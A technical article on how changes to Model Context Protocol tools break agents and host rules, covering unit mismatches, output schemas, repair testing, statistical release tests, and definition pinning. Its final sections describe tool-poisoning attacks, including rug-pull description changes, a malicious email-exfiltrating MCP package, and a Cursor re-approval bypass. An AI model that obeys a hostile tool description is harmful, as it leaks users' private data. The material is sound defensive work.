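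Rules that match tools by name can also break when a host combines tools from several servers. The Model Context Protocol recommends that hosts distinguish tools with the same name, for example by adding a server identifier as a prefix. It warns against using the name a server reports for itself, because two servers may report the same one. A rule for `billing_search` then depends on the host's naming scheme as well as the provider's. If the prefix comes from the connection name and the user renames the connection from `billing` to `finance`, the rule stops matching even though the provider has changed nothing.

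### A rule that reads dollars as cents

Suppose an American company pays its suppliers through an agent. A tool named `get_invoice` returns each bill with an `amount` in cents, and the host applies a rule before it pays:

```python
REVIEW_ABOVE = 50_000  # cents, or $500

def decide(invoice):
    if invoice["amount"] > REVIEW_ABOVE:
        return "ask a person"
    return "approve"
```

A bill for $6,200 arrives in cents as 620000, which is above the host's threshold of 50,000, so a person reviews it. After the provider switches the tool to dollars, the same bill arrives as 6200, and the host approves it. The company's limit has effectively risen from $500 to $50,000.

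If the provider has updated the description to "Amount in dollars", the model reads the amount as $6,200 and correctly reports to the user that it has paid an invoice for $6,200. Even a better model normally wouldn't spot the problem, because the rule that expects cents is in the host's code, which the model normally doesn't see.

### What an output schema can catch

The company could check each result against an output schema before applying the rule. MCP lets a server publish one. Before the July 2026 revision, an output schema had to describe an object, so the array that `search` returns was not a valid structured result. According to Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a schema can now use any keyword from the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, and a structured result can be any JSON value, including an array or a single number.

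An older client may reject a tool result that is a list or a bare number. SEP-2106, the Model Context Protocol proposal to allow these results, therefore has servers send a text copy as well.

The wider vocabulary also lets a schema set conditions. Caldeira's strict schema requires an approval code if a transfer exceeds 10,000, a rule that the loose version states only in its description. In the demonstration, an agent leaves out the code for a transfer of $12,500. The strict server returns an error that names the missing field, and the agent adds the code from the user's prompt and succeeds. The loose server returns "transfer rejected", and the agent stops. Even the strict schema compares numbers without units, so it can't establish that 12,500 means dollars.

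For the invoice rule, the company could use a schema like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 10000 },
    "unit": { "const": "cent" }
  },
  "required": ["id", "amount", "unit"]
}
```

The company has to keep this copy itself. A client that validates results against the server's latest schema checks only that the server follows its own current definition. If the provider changes the tool and the schema together, every result passes.

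Some parts of the schema catch far more than others. The alternatives in the last two rows need a differently named field or the company's own records.

| Check | $6,200, arriving as 6200 | $12,000, arriving as 12000 | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` is a number | Passes | Passes | Says nothing about the unit |
| `amount` is an integer | Passes | Passes | Catches only amounts with odd cents, such as 6200.50 |
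| `amount` is at least 10,000 | Caught | Passes | Also stops a genuine bill for $62 |
| `unit` is `cent` | Caught | Caught | The provider has to update `unit` |
| The field's name is `amount_cents` | Caught | Caught | The provider has to rename the field |
| The amount matches the purchase order | Caught | Caught | The company needs an order for every bill |

The range check catches the $6,200 bill but misses larger ones. With a minimum of 10,000 and an approval limit of 50,000, the host approves every bill from $10,000 to $50,000 after the switch. The company could close the gap by raising the minimum above 50,000, but then the check would reject every bill small enough for automatic approval. A range check is still worth having because the first small bill it stops may lead someone to investigate.

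A unit field works for bills of any size, but it reveals an otherwise silent change only if the program behind the tool sets `unit` and `amount` together. If a developer hardcodes `"unit": "cent"` in the handler and later changes only the calculation, the field is wrong and the check still passes. The purchase order check is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on the provider, since it compares the bill with something the company already knows.

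JSON Schema has no built-in way to represent units. It also can't require a list to be complete or in date order, or a total to equal the sum of its lines. Code can check the date order and the total, so the company would need ordinary code checks as well as a schema.

### Results that never arrive in structured form

A schema check needs a structured result, and many servers don't send one. *What MCP servers actually put on the wire*, a June 2026 survey of 22 popular open-source servers, found only three that did. Eight sent JSON as plain text, which a program can still parse, and ten sent rendered text such as prose, Markdown or YAML. The remaining server was from Supabase, a database platform. Its developers had written an output schema for every database tool, but a wrapper removed the schemas from the published list and left structured data out of the results. The servers were chosen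 to show different approaches, so the counts are only a rough guide to how common each approach is.

Code that works with rendered text has to search for a phrase such as "Total:" and read the number after it. If a provider rewords that line to make it clearer for models, the code breaks, and the change won't appear in any schema.

Server developers have a reason to return results as text. *Structured Content vs Content*, a companion survey of 18 clients, found that ten forwarded only the text part of a result to the model, four gave priority to the structured part, and four forwarded both. In August 2026, a user reported on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, that *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*. The server had sent valid data, but the model received nothing. Claude Code and the desktop apps of Claude and ChatGPT passed the same data to the model.

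Some hosts also give code and the model different copies of a result. LangChain, a framework for building agents, keeps the structured part for application code and shows the model only the text, according to a reply to *Why can the model see the structured content* on its forum. This saves tokens, since structured data can be very long. But if a server changes only one copy, the model may read "$6,200" while the approval rule reads 6200 as cents. Shortening a result can also cause problems. *agentix 0.22.1*, a small agent library for Rust, limits MCP results to 8,000 characters by default, according to its documentation. A program that tries to parse half a JSON document will fail, but one that reads a shortened list may run without an error even though items are missing.

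### Changes inside agent frameworks

In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (October 2026) systematically tested what happens to a result after it leaves the protocol. Patodiya sent 18 prepared results through each of four Python frameworks three times and recorded what application code received and what the framework prepared for the model. The tests stopped before any model was involved.

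Patodiya had defined what information a consumer needed from each result. A program might need to read the structured value from a separate field, tell an error from a success, or get the address of an attached file. In 13 cases, at least one framework preserved the required information and another didn't. Four cases involved structured values, two involved the error flag, and seven involved richer content such as images, audio and links.

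| Framework | Structured values available to application code | Structured values prepared for the model | Rich content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ADK | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| LangChain MCP Adapters | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| OpenAI Agents | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 8 |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 8 |

The low scores don't always mean the data is gone. Microsoft's framework converts structured values into JSON text, so a program that looks for a separate field finds none, but a program that parses the text may recover the value. OpenAI's low score for rich content came mostly from empty optional fields that its framework added. If a program treats empty fields as missing, the score rises to 7 of 8.

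The error flag matters more for a program that decides whether to continue. OpenAI Agents kept the flag for application code but left it out of the results it prepared for the model. A developer who reads the version prepared for the model can't use the flag to tell a failed call from a successful one.

Parsing the text is an obvious remedy, and Patodiya measured its effect on 96 recorded results from the structured-value tests. A reader that used only the structured field was right 49 times and returned no wrong values. A reader that fell back on parsing text was right 74 times but returned five wrong values. It also produced a value nine times when the original structured field was absent, compared with twice for the first reader. The fallback may be worthwhile for a display, but for a payment rule, a wrong value is much worse than a missing one that sends the bill to a person.

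In one deliberately contradictory result, the structured part contained the decision `deny` and the text contained `allow`. A program that read the text prepared for the model got `allow` with OpenAI's default settings and `deny` with an optional setting for structured output. So changing one framework setting, or installing a release with a different default, can reverse a rule's outcome even if the tool stays the same.

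The study doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Patodiya wrote the test results and kept the framework versions fixed. The tests used the November 2025 protocol revision because three of the four frameworks didn't yet support the library for the newer one.

### Letting a model repair the code

Interface changes that cause visible failures arguably no longer matter much, because a model can rewrite the broken code in minutes. If the provider renames `amount` and the parser stops with an error, a coding agent can read the new definition and correct the field name. But if the host approves a $6,200 bill by mistake, there is no error to prompt a repair.

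*Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested such repairs on 103 Java projects that no longer compiled after a library update. It gave a model the faulty code, the compiler's error message, the line that caused it and a list of differences between the two library versions. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, got 28 projects (27%) to compile and pass their existing tests, and it fixed 78% of the individual errors. With only the code and the error message, it repaired 24 projects, so the extra information helped only a little. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the success rate would surely be higher today.

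In one of the successful repairs, a method for creating documents had taken no arguments, but the new version required a base address for finding files. The model supplied the current folder. The compiler can confirm that the argument has the right type, but not that it is the folder the company's documents need.

The coffee-poll plugin comes from a collection of 100 harder cases, in which a library's behaviour changed but its interface didn't. Chen, Bi and colleagues first gave two inexpensive models the broken project and the error message. The models could look through the installed library, but in 61% of runs with one model and 83% with the other, they read neither its code nor its documentation. In about two thirds of the failed repairs, the model never identified the function that had changed.

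Their program, BBCFixer, finds that function before the model starts:

1. It runs the failing test with the old library and again with the new one, and records every call into the library.
2. It looks for calls whose return values differ, and ranks first those that come from the project's own code and from files named in the error.
3. It searches the differences between the two library versions for the top-ranked function. The full list has a median length of about 116,000 lines, far too long for a model to read.
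4. It gives the model the changed return value and the relevant lines.

With this help, the share of successful runs rose from 49.7% to 58.0% for one model and from 60.0% to 67.3% for the other. The main benefit was consistency. The number of cases repaired in all three attempts rose from 33 to 42 for the first model and from 42 to 56 for the second, while the number repaired at least once grew much less. Chen, Bi and colleagues judged the repairs by tests from a known fix, which the model hadn't seen. This is a fair measure in an experiment, but a company whose tool has just changed has no known fix to take tests from.

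### Wrong repairs that pass the check

In *Accepted but Wrong*, the source of the Python `sum()` example, Chen, Zhu and colleagues asked how many wrong repairs a company's check would let through. Their 73 tasks cover 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js and SQLite, and each task has a small program that must do the same job after the update as before. Seven tasks are controls that the update doesn't affect.

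The researchers built a finite set of possible repairs for each task so that they could measure a check without relying on one model's mistakes. They left gaps in the program and used the official documentation to write a menu of code fragments for each gap. Each combination of fragments was a possible repair, and the researchers ran them all on the new software with hidden inputs to find out which were correct. For the change to `sum()`, the menu gave six programs, one of them correct. Seven tasks had no correct program, so the right outcome for those was to release nothing.

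A release check then ran each program on inputs a company might typically use, and released it if the results met every stated requirement. The expected results came from the old program on the old software. With only these inputs, the check released 41.0% of the wrong programs, averaged over the 52 affected tasks in the test set. Adding one input to each task, written from the release note to exercise the documented change, reduced the share to 6.5%, and the check blocked no more correct programs than before (1.0%).

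Silent changes, where the old program still ran but gave a different result, gained the most. In those tasks, the share fell from 57.1% to 8.0%. Typical inputs are weak tests for such changes because they often give the same result before and after the change.

With the invoice rule, for example, suppose the company's typical bill is $120 and a model proposes one of three repairs after the switch to dollars.

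| New threshold | $120 | $6,200 | $500.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000, unchanged | Approves | Approves, wrongly | Approves, wrongly |
| 5,000 | Approves | Asks a person | Approves, wrongly |
| 500 | Approves | Asks a person | Asks a person |

All three pass a check with the typical bill. A $6,200 bill, chosen because of the unit change in the release note, exposes the first repair but not the second. Only a bill between $500 and $5,000 exposes the second, and one just above the limit exposes both.

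Chen, Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness when they added wrong programs that matched the old results on typical inputs. On average, 16.8% of these harder cases passed even with the extra input. Some had a slightly wrong limit or constant, and the researchers suggest testing values around the documented limit. The overall percentages also depend on the menu of fragments, so the reduction is more informative than either figure alone. With a larger menu, 27.8% of wrong programs passed on typical inputs, and 4.5% passed with the extra input.

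The researchers wrote both the extra inputs and the hidden ones, which could have made the extra inputs seem more effective than they were. To test this, they asked GPT-5.6-luna for up to three inputs per task, showing it the release note and the requirement but not the program or the hidden inputs. These inputs cut the share to 7.0%, almost as low as with the researchers' own inputs. Two smaller models did worse on a later, harder menu. The researchers had also asked GPT-5.6-luna to mark inputs for which the old result no longer applied. When they left out the marked inputs, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had often marked the ones that revealed the change.

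### Repairs without a menu

Real coding agents write whole programs, so the researchers repeated the test without a menu, using three models. Each model wrote four programs for each of the 52 tasks. The table shows how many programs ran without an error on the typical input.

| Model | Wrong programs | Wrong programs released with typical inputs | With the extra input |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 43 of 137 | 51.7% | 11.4% |
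| qwen3.6-35b | 65 of 174 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 23 of 199 | 71.3% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6-luna made far fewer mistakes, but the extra input exposed only four of the 15 wrong programs that had passed both the typical inputs and the model's own tests. Even with the extra input, 5.8% of GPT-5.6-luna's attempts ended in the release of a wrong program, compared with 2.9% for gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model's figure is lower partly because 30% of its responses weren't usable programs.

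This result is uncertain, since the 23 wrong programs came from only nine documented changes. GPT-5.6-luna is also a low-cost model, and the researchers didn't test a flagship model as a repairer.

The study's tests and conclusions do not cover web APIs. An earlier exploratory sample by the same team included six API tasks and gives some reason for caution. Three repairs completed the request and returned every required field but failed the benchmark's validation. In each case, the task called for a new login, but the repaired program reused an old access token that the simulated service happened to accept.

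The three methods also depend on information that a user of a remote tool may not have.

| Method | What it needs | Whether a company has it after a remote MCP tool changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes and colleagues' Byam | Compiler errors and a list of interface differences | Only if it generates a typed client from the schema and the change affects that schema |
| BBCFixer | A failing test and both versions of the library | Only if it has a suitable test and has saved results from the old version |
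| An input written from the release note | A release note and the old program's results | Only if the provider announces the change and the company has saved old results |

Once the provider replaces `get_invoice`, a company can't run the old version to find out what its program used to do, as it could with an old version of Python. To use either of the last two methods, it would have to save a few results while the tool still works, including bills on both sides of the $500 limit, along with the decision each should produce.

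## Testing whether a change breaks callers that behave probabilistically

A company can test a script against saved results because the script behaves the same way every time. A language model can write different calls from the same request and tool definition, so a single run, whether it succeeds or fails, doesn't show whether a new version of a tool breaks an agent.

Suppose an agent finds the right invoice for 90% of requests with the old definition of `search` and for 85% with a new one. With the new definition, it sometimes puts an invoice number in the customer field or uses another tool. The share of wrong answers has risen by half, from 10% to 15%, but the server has logged no errors because all the calls are valid.

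Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a proposed method for testing agents, defines a regression as a fall in the success rate p by more than a chosen tolerance δ:

p_new < p_base − δ

By this definition, a tool version is compatible with a particular combination of model, host and set of tasks, so the same version can pass with one model and fail with another.

### Wording as part of the contract

A provider can lower the success rate by editing only a tool's description. To isolate the effect on tool choice, Faghih, Wang and colleagues offered models two identical tools and edited the description of one (*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, 2025). With the most effective edits, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tool more than ten times as often as the unedited one. The order of the tools also affected the choice, so a fair test has to try both orders.

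Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers on six qualities, such as a clear purpose and stated limitations. An average score below 3 out of 5 on any quality counted as a defect, and 97.1% of descriptions had at least one. This figure is so high because one weak quality is enough to count. Only 10.4% of descriptions had both a clear purpose and adequate guidance on when and how to use the tool, and 56% didn't make their purpose clear. PayPal's description of `create_invoice`, for example, was just "Creates PayPal Invoice Link."

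The team then had GPT-4.1-mini write fuller descriptions and tested them with four models on the 231 tasks in the MCP-Universe benchmark. The median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points, but the median number of steps per task rose by 67%. An edit that helps an agent succeed can therefore still make it exceed its step limit.

Success fell in four of the 24 combinations of model and subject area (16.67%). Judging by the percentages, three of these drops were one task each, which could easily be chance. The fourth was a drop of five tasks out of 55 in web search, but the team had also replaced the benchmark's search server. For three of the models, the "before" scores came from an earlier study. The results are good evidence that descriptions matter, but weak evidence that fuller descriptions lower success in a sixth of cases.

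In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite tool descriptions and left each tool's schema unchanged. GPT-4.1 then used tools that the small model hadn't seen in training.

| Test | Requests completed with original descriptions | With rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 60.7% |
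| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 49.3% |

In these tests, the researchers corrected the agent after each wrong tool choice, so the rates are higher than an unaided agent would achieve. In a separate test without this help, they added up to 150 other tools, and the rewritten descriptions improved success by an average of 61% relative to the originals. The gains were much smaller on a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, at 2.4 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and up to 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro.

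In one example from Guo and colleagues, a tool that finds a work's publication year received the phrase "Law of Universal Gravitation". After the description specified that the tool needed the full title, the agent sent the title of Newton's *Principia* and the call worked. Both arguments were strings, so a schema comparison would show no difference. Guo and colleagues warn, however, that their model may add limits that the server doesn't enforce. A rewritten description can therefore raise the success rate while still describing the tool incorrectly.

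### A release test in four steps

The provider of `search` could test a new version in this order, starting with the cheapest check:

1. Compare the structure of the old and new definitions.
2. Run contract tests for scripts and other deterministic callers.
3. Give several models the same tasks with both versions.
4. Release the new version to a small share of users and watch what happens.

Programs for the first step already exist for conventional APIs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe AutoGuard, which compares successive OpenAPI descriptions and flags changes to methods, parameters, responses and schemas. A similar program for MCP would compare two saved responses to `tools/list`. It would need different rules for inputs and outputs, because a new required field breaks callers if it is in the input but is usually harmless in the output. This check takes seconds and gives the same result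 every time. It can show that a description has changed, but not whether the change matters.

For the second step, the provider can use consumer-driven contract testing, in which each consumer supplies tests for the behaviour it relies on and the provider runs them before every release. The owner of an invoice script might supply this one, which uses a test customer with three invoices:

```python
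def test_latest_invoices():
    result = call("search", {"query": "Test customer", "limit": 2})
    assert [r["id"] for r in result] == ["inv_003", "inv_002"]
    assert result[0]["amount"] == 1240.5
```

The test fails if the order, the unit or the name of `limit` changes. It doesn't check the customer's name in the result, so the provider knows this script doesn't need that field. But the provider of a public server doesn't know most of its consumers, and the tests cover only what somebody thought to write down. The provider can partly make up for this by replaying calls recorded under the old definition, which also shows what would happen to agents that still have an old copy.

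| Change to `search` | Structural comparison | Contract test above | Tasks with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| `limit` becomes `max_results` | Flags the change | Fails | Probably succeed, because models read the new name |
| `amount` switches to cents, with a new description | Shows only a text edit | Fails | Probably succeed |
| The oldest invoice comes first | Shows nothing | Fails | Fail if a task asks for the latest invoice |
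| A new description leads models to another tool | Shows only a text edit | Passes | Fail more often if the other tool is in the test |

Of the steps before release, only the third tests how models react to the wording. It should include the other tools a host is likely to offer. Its tasks should have known answers and start from the same data each time. At least one task should exercise the documented change, because typical inputs often miss it, as with the code repairs that Chen and colleagues tested.

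A staged rollout exposes the change to hosts, saved prompts and models that the provider didn't think of. The provider should assign whole users or hosts to a version, so that a model never reads one version's definition and calls the other version. Warning signs include more rejected calls, more empty results, and repeated searches with slightly different words. But the provider sees only the calls, not the user's request, so if traffic falls by a tenth, agents may be finding the right invoice sooner, or they may have switched to another tool. A short rollout will also miss a script that runs once a quarter.

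### How many runs it takes

The number of runs in the third step depends on the smallest fall that the provider wants to detect. Suppose the provider wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With a two-sided test and independent runs, each version needs

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.875 × 0.125) + 0.8416 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 686

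0.875 is the average of the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.8416 are the values from the normal distribution for the chosen error risks. The provider needs 686 runs per version, or 1,372 for each model. Detecting a fall to 80% would take only 199 runs per version, because a difference twice as large is much easier to distinguish from noise.

With 50 runs per version, the provider would detect the fall to 85% only about one time in nine. The rest of the time, the test would find no significant difference, which the provider might mistake for proof of compatibility. Bhardwaj therefore uses three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive.

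The provider can set a tolerance in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and pass the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the change excludes any larger fall. If the true rate stays at 90%, about 566 runs per version give an 80% chance of passing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its bounds in advance, and it compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. The provider could likewise test the old version of `search` against itself to see how often the procedure raises a false alarm.

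Testing a change on several models raises the chance of a false alarm. With three models and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one is about 14% if the tests are independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, includes corrections for this. In a reanalysis of nine models' scores on a test with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks were no longer significant after correction.

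### Pairing runs by task

The provider can often manage with fewer runs by giving both versions the same tasks and comparing the results task by task. Some requests are hard with any definition, and pairing stops these differences in difficulty from obscuring the effect of the change. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that, for one run per task and version, comes down to

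n = (1.96 + 0.8416)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference in score between the two versions on a task, and δ is the drop the test should detect. The table shows three ways the success rate could fall from 90% to 85%.

| Tasks solved only with the old version | Tasks solved only with the new version | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 8.5% | 683 |
| 7% | 2% | 275 |
| 5% | 0% | 150 |

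In the first row, success with one version is unrelated to success with the other, so pairing doesn't help. The small difference from 686 comes from the simpler formula. In the last row, the new version fails some tasks the old one solved and solves no new ones, so 150 tasks are enough. Real results will usually fall in between, because a model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next even if the definition stays the same, and pairing can't remove this randomness.

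The study by Hasan and colleagues shows the benefit of a paired test. They ran one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on 231 tasks with both sets of descriptions. It solved 36 with the originals and 49 with the fuller ones. Their paired test, McNemar's, uses only the tasks where the two outcomes differ, and it gave a p-value of 0.02. An unpaired test of the same totals would give about 0.12, which most researchers wouldn't consider significant.

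### Why repeating one task is not enough

A provider with only 49 tasks might run each one 14 times to reach 686 runs. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they contain less information than 686 different tasks. If the correlation between two runs of a task is 0.5, the runs are worth about as much as

686 / (1 + 13 × 0.5) ≈ 91

independent ones. At the extreme, 686 runs of one task measure the success rate on that task very precisely and reveal nothing about the others.

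Miller found the same problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was about three times as large when he accounted for the grouping. Likewise, in a staged rollout, 10,000 calls from three hosts are much weaker evidence than 10,000 calls from thousands of hosts.

Repeating each task helps up to a point because it averages out the model's randomness. In an example by Miller with 198 questions and assumed variances, increasing the runs per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By his formula, unlimited repetition would reduce it only to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller difference requires more tasks. If the provider cares only about a fixed list of important tasks, repeating those is the right design, but the result applies only to that list.

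### What the runs cost

Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 1,372 runs would cost about $7,000 to $21,000 for one model. His own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, and at that rate the same test would cost $41. A provider of a simple search tool can probably afford the full test for every release, while a provider whose tool is used in hour-long workflows may have to save it for major changes.

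Sequential testing reduces the number of runs needed by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once it is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments, it cut the number of runs by 78%. It needs stopping rules designed for repeated checks. If a provider simply stops the first time an ordinary test becomes significant, the false alarm rate rises well above 5%.

Bhardwaj also compares records of how agents worked, such as which tools they used, not just whether they succeeded. This method detected changes 86% of the time in a setting where pass/fail results detected none. But an agent can reach the same correct answer by a new route, so a changed pattern is a reason to run more tasks and doesn't by itself show that the release is broken.

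### When the model changes and the tool does not

The success rate can also fall when the host upgrades its model, even if the provider changes nothing. A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, cited by Hasan and colleagues, found that prompts that left requirements unstated were up to twice as likely to regress across model versions. A vague tool description might carry the same risk, because each model fills the gaps differently.

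Guo and colleagues found a possible case of tool descriptions becoming less effective with a newer model. They tested EasyTool, an earlier method of rewriting descriptions that its developers had designed around older models such as ChatGPT and Vicuna-30B. On the hardest group of StableToolBench tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 41.4% of steps with EasyTool's descriptions and 50.7% with the originals. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the change of model, but they didn't rerun the older models to check. On RestBench, EasyTool's descriptions did better than the originals, so the change of model can't be the whole explanation.

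Anthropic links versions of its own tools to its models. According to Anthropic's *Tool reference*, most of these tools have a date in their type name, and Anthropic releases a new version when the behaviour, schema or model support changes. Older versions remain available, but not necessarily for newer models. A 2025 copy of Anthropic's *text editor tool* documentation paired Claude 4 models with `text_editor_20250728`, which lacked the earlier `undo_edit` command. It did not guarantee that older versions would work with newer models.

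Some of these mismatches cause visible errors. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 use `computer_toolset_20260801` to operate a computer. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, if a host upgrades to either model but still declares the earlier `computer_20251124`, the request fails with a 400 error everywhere except on Amazon Bedrock. With that error, the developer finds out on the first request. Anthropic's tool search also accepts names without a date, which always select the latest version, so a host that uses them can receive a new version without requesting it.

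The invoice company has no such arrangement. Its `search` tool works with whatever model a host chooses, and nobody tells the company about an upgrade. The host is in a better position to test one, by keeping the definitions fixed and running the same tasks with both models. If the tool and the model change in the same week, the host needs all four combinations to find the cause. These success rates are invented to show why:

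| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old `search` | 90% | 94% |
| New `search` | 88% | 86% |

Success fell from 90% in the first week to 86% in the second. Going back to the old definition would raise it to 94%, while going back to the old model would raise it only to 88%. A team that compares only the two weeks may blame the new model, even though the new model does better than the old one when both use the old definition.

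## Pinning definitions and asking for approval again

Release tests catch a provider's honest mistakes, but they don't protect callers if the provider, or an intruder who has taken over its server, changes a tool to do harm. A model that adapts when `query` becomes `text` may follow a malicious new description just as readily.

Security researchers call a harmful change to an approved tool a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) gives the invented example of a wallpaper tool that a user approves for downloading pictures. Weeks later, the tool starts uploading the user's financial documents. Its name and version number stay the same, so nothing triggers the host to request approval again.

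### Two cases from 2025

In September 2025, someone published an npm package called `postmark-mcp` that posed as a product of the email company Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor built trust over 15 versions, then used version 1.0.16 to send hidden copies of users' emails to an outside server. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the package was downloaded 1,500 times a week.

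The server gained trust quickly. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. OSV's public warning record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. The attacker had added one line of code to the server, so the tool's published definition probably didn't change.

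The other case involved the code editor Cursor. A shared project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Cursor asked the user to approve each entry once and tied the approval to the entry's name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) demonstrated in *CVE-2025-54136* that anyone who could edit the project could get a harmless command approved and replace it later. Cursor then ran the new command without asking. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10.

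Cursor released a fix on 29 July 2025, 13 days after the researchers reported the problem. In their tests of the new version, even adding a space to an entry triggered a new approval prompt.

### Pinning step by step

To pin a tool, the host records the definition that the user approved and checks later definitions against it.

1. The host puts the definition into a standard form. JSON allows fields in any order, so the host sorts them and removes optional spaces.
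2. It computes a hash, a short string that for practical purposes is different for every different text.
3. When the user approves the tool, the host stores the hash with the tool's name and the server's address. It should also store the definition itself, because a hash can't show what changed.
4. Each time the host fetches the tool list, it computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.
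5. If the hashes match, the host shows the definition to the model. If they differ, it blocks the tool or asks the user again.

The core of this takes only a few lines:

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(definition):
    text = json.dumps(definition, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

def check(server, definition, approved):
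    key = (server, definition["name"])
    if key not in approved:
        return "new tool: ask"
    if approved[key] != fingerprint(definition):
        return "changed tool: ask"
    return "use"
```

The host has to keep a changed definition out of the model's prompt until the user approves it. A hostile description can influence the model as soon as it is in the prompt, even if the model never calls that tool.

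`server` should be the address or launch command from the host's own settings, not the name the server reports. In the personal project *hardened-mcp-server*, the developer jkelly-dev1 had one server copy another's name and definition. The impostor passed the check when the pin was tied to the reported name, but counted as a new server when the pin was tied to the launch command.

The host must also fetch the tool list often enough to catch changes. In a simulation by jkelly-dev1, a server changed a tool after approval while a host made twelve calls, 30 seconds apart. When the host accepted the server's suggested cache lifetime of five minutes, it made nine calls after the change but before detecting it. Limiting the lifetime to one minute reduced this to one call. Fetching the list before every call reduced it to zero but required an extra request each time.

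Pinning at first use assumes that the tool was harmless when the user approved it. If the description already contained a hostile instruction, the host will keep that instruction in place and report that nothing has changed.

### Which fields to include

The hash should include the tool's description as well as its name and argument types. A developer used to conventional APIs might leave the description out, since the name and types determine which calls are valid. But suppose a new description of `search` tells the model to add other details from the conversation to `query`. The argument is still a string, so a hash of only the name and types stays the same while the model starts to send the provider private information. Faghih and colleagues' experiment showed how strongly such text can steer a model. The hash should also include descriptions of individual arguments, as the note about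 station codes in Liu's train example showed.

Hashing only the name and main description is also not enough. jkelly-dev1 tested different sets of fields on eight harmful changes and three harmless ones, using five ways to convert the definition to a standard form.

| What the hash covers | Harmful changes detected | Harmless changes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Name and description | 1 or 2 of 8 | 0 to 2 of 3 |
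| Every field in the official definition format | 5 or 6 of 8 | 0 to 3 of 3 |
| Everything the server sent | 6 or 7 of 8 | 0 to 3 of 3 |

The developer picked the eight changes, so the counts don't show what share of real attacks each hash would catch. Most of the changes that the second hash missed were in fields that an approval dialog typically doesn't display. No hash caught a change to a schema stored at another web address, because the definition contained only a link to it.

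The choice of standard form explains the ranges in the table. For a hash of everything the server sent, sorting the fields and filling in internal references cut the false alarms from three to one without losing any detections. Ignoring spacing and invisible characters removed the last false alarm but also hid one harmful change. Both sides of a comparison must use the same form. When Bharti compared raw registry text with hashes his system had computed after trimming spaces, 34 of 781 descriptions wrongly appeared to have changed.

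Most changes outside the description may matter less to the model than to the host. jkelly-dev1 tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-terra on five such changes, with six trials for each, and most made no visible difference. In one case, Claude refused the altered tool in all six trials, while GPT-5.6-terra called it every time. With only six trials, the test could easily have missed a change that misled a model in a third of calls. A host should still include these fields in the pinned definition, because it may use a tool's `annotations` to decide when to ask for confirmation.

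### What a signature adds

Bhatt and colleagues propose an extension of MCP called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). The provider gives each tool definition a version number and signs the definition with a private key. Any change requires a new version and signature. The host checks the signature with the provider's public key, then compares the definition with the one the user approved.

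| What the host receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| A missing or invalid signature | Rejects the tool, hides it or warns the user |
| The approved version with the same content | Uses it |
| The approved version with different content | Reports tampering and asks again |
| A newer version | Asks again |
| An older version | Allows, warns or blocks, depending on the host's policy |

A hash recorded at first use shows only that a definition has changed, while the signature also shows whether the holder of the provider's key made the change. An intruder who controls the server but doesn't have the key can't produce a valid update. If the content changes but the version number doesn't, and the new signature is valid, the key holder has signed two different definitions under the same version number, which the rules forbid.

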